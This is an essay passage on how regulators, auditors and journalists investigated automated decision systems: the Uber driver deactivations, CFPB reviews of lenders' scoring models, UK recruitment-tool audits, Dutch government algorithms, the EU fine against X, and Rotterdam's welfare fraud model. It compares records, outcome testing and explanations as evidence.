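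PersonalData.io, a Swiss group, helped French Uber drivers request their data and information about the automated decisions that affected their work. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, then complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch data protection authority took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

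Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, for example for apparently taking a detour to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and the authority found that it removed some of them permanently. These decisions were unlawful because of what CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) calls the "complete absence of human intervention".

To prove that nobody intervened, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened between the fraud alert and the account's deactivation. If the software flagged a driver at 14:02:10 and closed his account a second later, nobody reviewed his case. If an employee opened the file first and spent ten minutes on it, the investigator must also find out whether she had the authority to leave the account open. The investigator can answer both questions using logs and interviews, but not using a list of the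 factors behind the alert, because that list would be the same in either case.

Outsiders can't yet check which records the authority relied on. It had not published the full decision when Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* appeared, and the official summaries describe the findings without the evidence for them. The CNIL adds only that it took part in the checks and helped analyse the results.

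The evidence matters because Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Records of individual cases should be able to confirm or refute this. Uber defends its suspensions for suspected fraud by saying they were usually brief, which raises the legal question of whether losing a few days' income affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply.

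Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because, it says, few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but that figure covers only one year and one of the two reasons for deactivation. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the authority has not published its own count. He calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide 2025 turnover, a little under half the legal maximum of 4%.

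It is less clear what the authority meant by too little information. The official summary cites Article 13, which requires a firm to tell people about automated decision-making when it collects their data. But a spokesman for the authority told Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*, that drivers had not learned enough about why they were deactivated to understand and challenge the decisions. That sounds closer to the explanation of an individual result that the CJEU found Article 15 to require. The authority may have objected to Uber's general notices, to its messages after a deactivation, or to both. It could have assessed either by reading them, without testing whether an explanation matched the software.

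Such evidence can be simple, as in an earlier fine from the same complaint. In December 2023, the authority fined Uber €10 million for failures of transparency. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), one failure was that Uber gave drivers its guidance notes only in English, which anyone could confirm by opening the notes.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already rejected Uber's claims about human review in April 2023, in a separate case about drivers from the UK and Portugal. It found that the reviews were only symbolic and that trade secrets did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber did not comply, and the drivers had to return to court to enforce their right to an explanation. In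 October, the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days.

Future cases may be somewhat easier to prove. The Platform Work Directive, which EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to bring into national law, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Investigators will therefore no longer have to show that a brief suspension had a significant effect, but they will still need to find out who made the decision.

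### American examinations of credit models

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can examine lenders without waiting for a complaint. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes what teams of examiners, data scientists, economists and lawyers found in the scoring models of credit card and car lenders. It is the clearest published account of supervisors examining such models directly.

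The teams that examined credit card lenders began by running their own statistical analyses of outcomes. They found that Black and Hispanic applicants were approved less often than white applicants and received worse pricing. Some of the scoring models contributed to these gaps, apparently because of how the lenders had developed or used them.

The examiners then built alternatives to the lenders' models with open-source software designed to reduce disparities. They kept the same credit strategy and type of machine learning algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well as the original.

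The examiners might retrain the trees used by Anna's lender on the same repayment records, penalising a wide gap in approval rates between men and women as well as wrong predictions. Suppose one new version approved 68% of men and 66% of women, compared with 70% and 61% originally, and the borrowers it approved defaulted no more often. The lender would then have trouble claiming that it needed the original version. The examiners would not have to find out why the original disadvantaged women, or whether anyone had intended it.

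Finding less discriminatory alternatives to a lender's model takes much more than black-box access. To rebuild the model the way the lender built it, the examiners must have had the lender's data and known how it trained the model. They also needed the lender's account of its business needs, since an alternative counts only if it meets them. The examiners told the lenders to write those needs down, to set a standard for measuring whether a model met them, and to search for less discriminatory models whenever a test revealed a disparity.

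At the car lenders, the examiners based their findings largely on missing records. Some of the models used more than a thousand inputs, and the lenders had no adequate process for checking whether an input might stand in for race or another protected trait before using it in a model. They kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much, and could not show a clear business reason for using some of the inputs most closely related to protected traits. The examiners considered the number of inputs a risk in itself because it made proxies hard to monitor. Rudin would agree, although the examiners asked for better review rather than a simpler model.

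The examiners also looked at the letters that the car lenders sent to applicants they refused, and found that the lenders had never validated how they selected the reasons they gave. The CFPB accepts post-hoc explanation methods for this purpose, but only if the lender can show that the method is accurate. It directed the lenders to test their methods, and they responded with new policies and reports on their efforts, which the examiners were still reviewing in January 2025.

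Anna's lender could run such a test by taking 500 refused applications, correcting the problem named in each letter, and scoring them again. Without the missed payment, Anna would score 650, so that reason would pass. If the letter had instead given her time in the job as the reason, the test would reveal the mistake, because she already earns the maximum for that input and no change to it could raise her score. The lender could run the test without anyone agreeing on how to divide 60 points between two inputs.

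The CFPB's account has serious limits as evidence. It omits the lenders' names, the size of any disparity, and how close in accuracy a "comparable" model had to be. It uses the plural "institutions" even when a finding concerns only one. The lenders had no public opportunity to respond, and no court tested the findings. A lender might have argued, for example, that an alternative model did well on old data but would do worse in a recession.

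Federal examiners appear to have largely stopped searching for less discriminatory models. The CFPB published the report on the last Friday before President Trump's inauguration, and lawyers at Troutman think it did so partly to put its thinking on the record. In April 2025, the bureau's chief legal officer told staff to halve the number of examinations and to pursue lending discrimination only where they had proof of intent and identifiable victims. Examiners who start from a statistical gap, as the card teams did, would seldom have either. The bureau later proposed to stop recognising disparate impact claims.

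Some states have continued to investigate. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that it failed to test its underwriting models for unequal effects and gave rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for the refusals.

### Recruitment tools in the UK

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools from August 2023 to May 2024, and relied on the companies' consent for every audit. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*, the audits covered software that finds, screens and selects candidates, but not generative AI or tools that process biometric data.

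The ICO (2024) reported that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. An auditor can find such a filter by using the recruiter's search screen. An explanation of how the model ranks the remaining candidates would not reveal the filter, because the model never ranks the candidates who were filtered out.

Other tools guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names. The ICO told the providers to ask candidates for this information instead and to check regularly for discrimination. Asking is more accurate, but some candidates may not answer, which would leave auditors with the same data gaps as in New York's bias audits.

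The ICO also found tools that collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely in databases of potential candidates. Those people could hardly have complained about a decision or asked for an explanation, because they didn't know a company held their data. Discovering this required access to the company's databases, or at least to its account of them.

According to the National Law Review, the ICO's auditors made 296 recommendations and found a lack of accuracy testing. They were assessing compliance with data protection law, so the model was only one part of what they examined.

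The companies accepted every recommendation at least in part. Tech Monitor reports that they accepted 97% in full, which would leave about nine accepted only in part. The ICO says it confirmed that the companies had carried out the agreed actions, although one company quoted in the same announcement was still "actively working to implement" them. Audits by consent can get results, but a company that expected to do badly could have declined to take part, so the findings may understate the problems in the industry.

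The ICO has also looked at employers that use such tools. It concluded that they "have more work to do" to respect people's information rights, according to the law firm Wiggin. Even when a vendor follows good practice, an employer can set a bad threshold or ignore its instructions.

### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the central government's spending and management, can examine ministries without their consent. In May 2022, it published a review of nine algorithms that affected citizens, including one that assessed the quality of photographs for identity documents and one that the police used to predict where crimes would occur. Three of the nine met all of its basic requirements.

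The auditors used a framework they had published the year before. It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and computer security, with ethical questions in each area. The framework worked for both simple rules and machine learning because most of its questions are about the organisation. An auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model a system contains to ask who is responsible for it, who can change it, and what its users do when it goes wrong.

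The office in charge of identity data had outsourced the development and running of its photo algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what. It couldn't check for itself whether the algorithm assessed photographs correctly, which could have led to discrimination against some groups. The police had not checked their crime prediction system for bias. Other agencies risked data leaks or unauthorised access.

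The review found that the police hadn't checked their predictions for bias and so didn't know whether they were skewed, but it didn't establish whether they were. The auditors would have had to compare predictions with reported crimes in different neighbourhoods, and reported crimes partly reflect where officers have been looking. The Court of Audit's approach is good at finding organisations that have lost control of a system, and it lets a small team review nine systems in one project. But an agency with excellent records and a discriminatory model might do well in such a review if nobody tested the model.

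The Court of Audit also asked whether agencies told citizens that they used an algorithm and how it worked. As in the UK, the auditors treated this as a duty the agencies owed the public. They didn't use the resulting explanations to judge the algorithms.

### The Commission's decision on X

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. The social network X was fined €120 million on three grounds. X sold blue checkmarks that looked like proof of identity without meaningfully verifying who had bought them. Its public archive of advertisements lacked important information, such as who had paid for an advertisement. It also put unnecessary barriers to researchers' access to public data.

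When the Commission announced its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, it said it had analysed internal company documents, interviewed experts and worked with national regulators. But people outside X could observe much of what the Commission objected to. Anyone could buy a checkmark or search the advertisement archive, and X's terms of service listed what researchers were not allowed to do. None of the three objections required an explanation of how X's algorithms choose what people see.

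The Commission used much stronger powers to investigate X's recommender system. In January 2025, it asked X for internal documents on the system and any recent changes to it, and ordered the company to keep documents on future changes until the end of the year. It also asked for access to some of X's commercial interfaces to investigate for itself how posts spread and how X moderated them. The December fine did not deal with the recommender, so it is not evidence of whether the documents and access together were enough.

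The case may therefore reflect which breaches were easiest to prove more than which mattered most, because a regulator facing a company with good lawyers has good reason to start with breaches it can demonstrate with a screenshot.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

The most detailed account of a decision-making model in use came from journalists, who had no power to compel disclosure. In March 2023, Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an analysis of a model that Rotterdam had used to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. They had used freedom of information requests to get documents from the city, and eventually obtained the model and its training data.

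The consultancy Accenture had built the first version. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs to rank around 30,000 people by risk. The inputs included age, gender, language skills and the length of a person's last relationship. Some inputs came from caseworkers' opinions of the person.

The journalists had the model on their own computers, so they could change one detail about a person and rerun the model as often as they liked. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. Rotterdam could not restrict the number of queries or answer them with a different model, and it did not know what the journalists would test.

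The training data revealed a problem that queries alone would probably have missed. Caseworkers could write comments about people, and the system reduced some of these to 1 for a comment and 0 for no comment. A compliment and a complaint therefore had the same effect. A feature attribution might correctly have shown that a caseworker's comment raised someone's score, and a reader would naturally have assumed that the comment was bad. Discovering the mistake required seeing how the city had turned the comments into numbers.

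The journalists' method also has weaknesses. Changing a woman's record to a man's while leaving the other 314 inputs alone shows the effect of the gender input, but not how much more often the city investigated women, because men and women on welfare also differ in other respects. The training data came from people the city had investigated in the past, who were not a random sample of everyone on welfare, so the journalists could not count how the model had treated the whole population, as Amsterdam's officials could in their later pilot.

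Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, before the journalists completed their analysis. Earlier that year, after an ordinary audit, the city's own audit office had warned that the model could produce biased results. That was two years before anyone outside the city could show in detail how the model behaved. The journalists' work was still valuable, because people who had been under investigation could see for the first time which facts about them had counted.

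### What the six cases support

| Case | Examiner and power | Main evidence | What decided the finding | Role of an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2026 | Dutch data protection authority, with legal powers | Not published in detail | Nobody reviewed the deactivations, and drivers learned too little about them | Its inadequacy was part of the breach |
| US lenders, 2025 | Federal supervisor, with legal powers | Lenders' data, models and policies | Unequal outcomes, better alternatives and missing checks | Examiners found that lenders had not validated it |
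| UK recruitment tools, 2024 | Data protection regulator, by consent | What the companies agreed to show | Unfair filters, guessed traits and excessive data | Candidates were owed clearer information |
| Dutch government, 2022 | State auditor, with legal powers | Records and answers from the agencies | Missing controls, agreements and bias checks | One requirement among many |
| X, 2025 | European Commission, with legal powers | Internal documents, experts and the service itself | Misleading checkmarks and barriers to information | None |
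| Rotterdam, 2023 | Journalists, through freedom of information law | The model and its training data | The effect of changing details about a person | The journalists produced their own |

The cases most strongly support the argument for access to records. Examiners used records, or noted that they were missing, in nearly every case, often to establish facts that no account of a model could have given them. The cases also support testing decisions directly, since the American examiners started with unequal outcomes and the journalists in Rotterdam learned most of what they knew by running the model. But both groups needed far more than a few queries. The examiners had to retrain the lenders' models, and the journalists had to look at the training data to understand the comments.

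Explanations may still be useful to an auditor. In four of the six cases, the main question was what an organisation had done or failed to do, and an explanation of a model could hardly have answered it. Only the American examiners and the journalists studied in detail how models treated people. Nobody repeated either investigation with a good explanation tool, which might have saved the examiners and journalists time, as it did for auditors in the simulated audits by Yadav and colleagues.

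Information given to individuals also played a larger part than the table suggests. The Dutch authority might never have opened its case if drivers had not asked Uber for their data. People who know that an automated system suspended them can complain, while the candidates in the recruitment databases had no reason to. A right to information can therefore help a regulator decide what to investigate, even if the regulator never relies on the explanation itself.

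Six cases can't show how often any of this happens. The Uber case began with a complaint, and the Rotterdam case became known because journalists obtained the model, which they had failed to do in other cities. Regulators wrote most of the public accounts themselves and had little reason to say much about evidence that didn't help them. They may also prefer cases they can prove with documents, which would make explanations look less important than they are.

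None of the six examiners reported checking an individual's explanation against the model that made the decision. The CFPB came closest by criticising the lenders for not making this check and telling them to do so. A European authority that enforces the CJEU's 2025 ruling will have to make the check itself, comparing a letter like Anna's with the March model.
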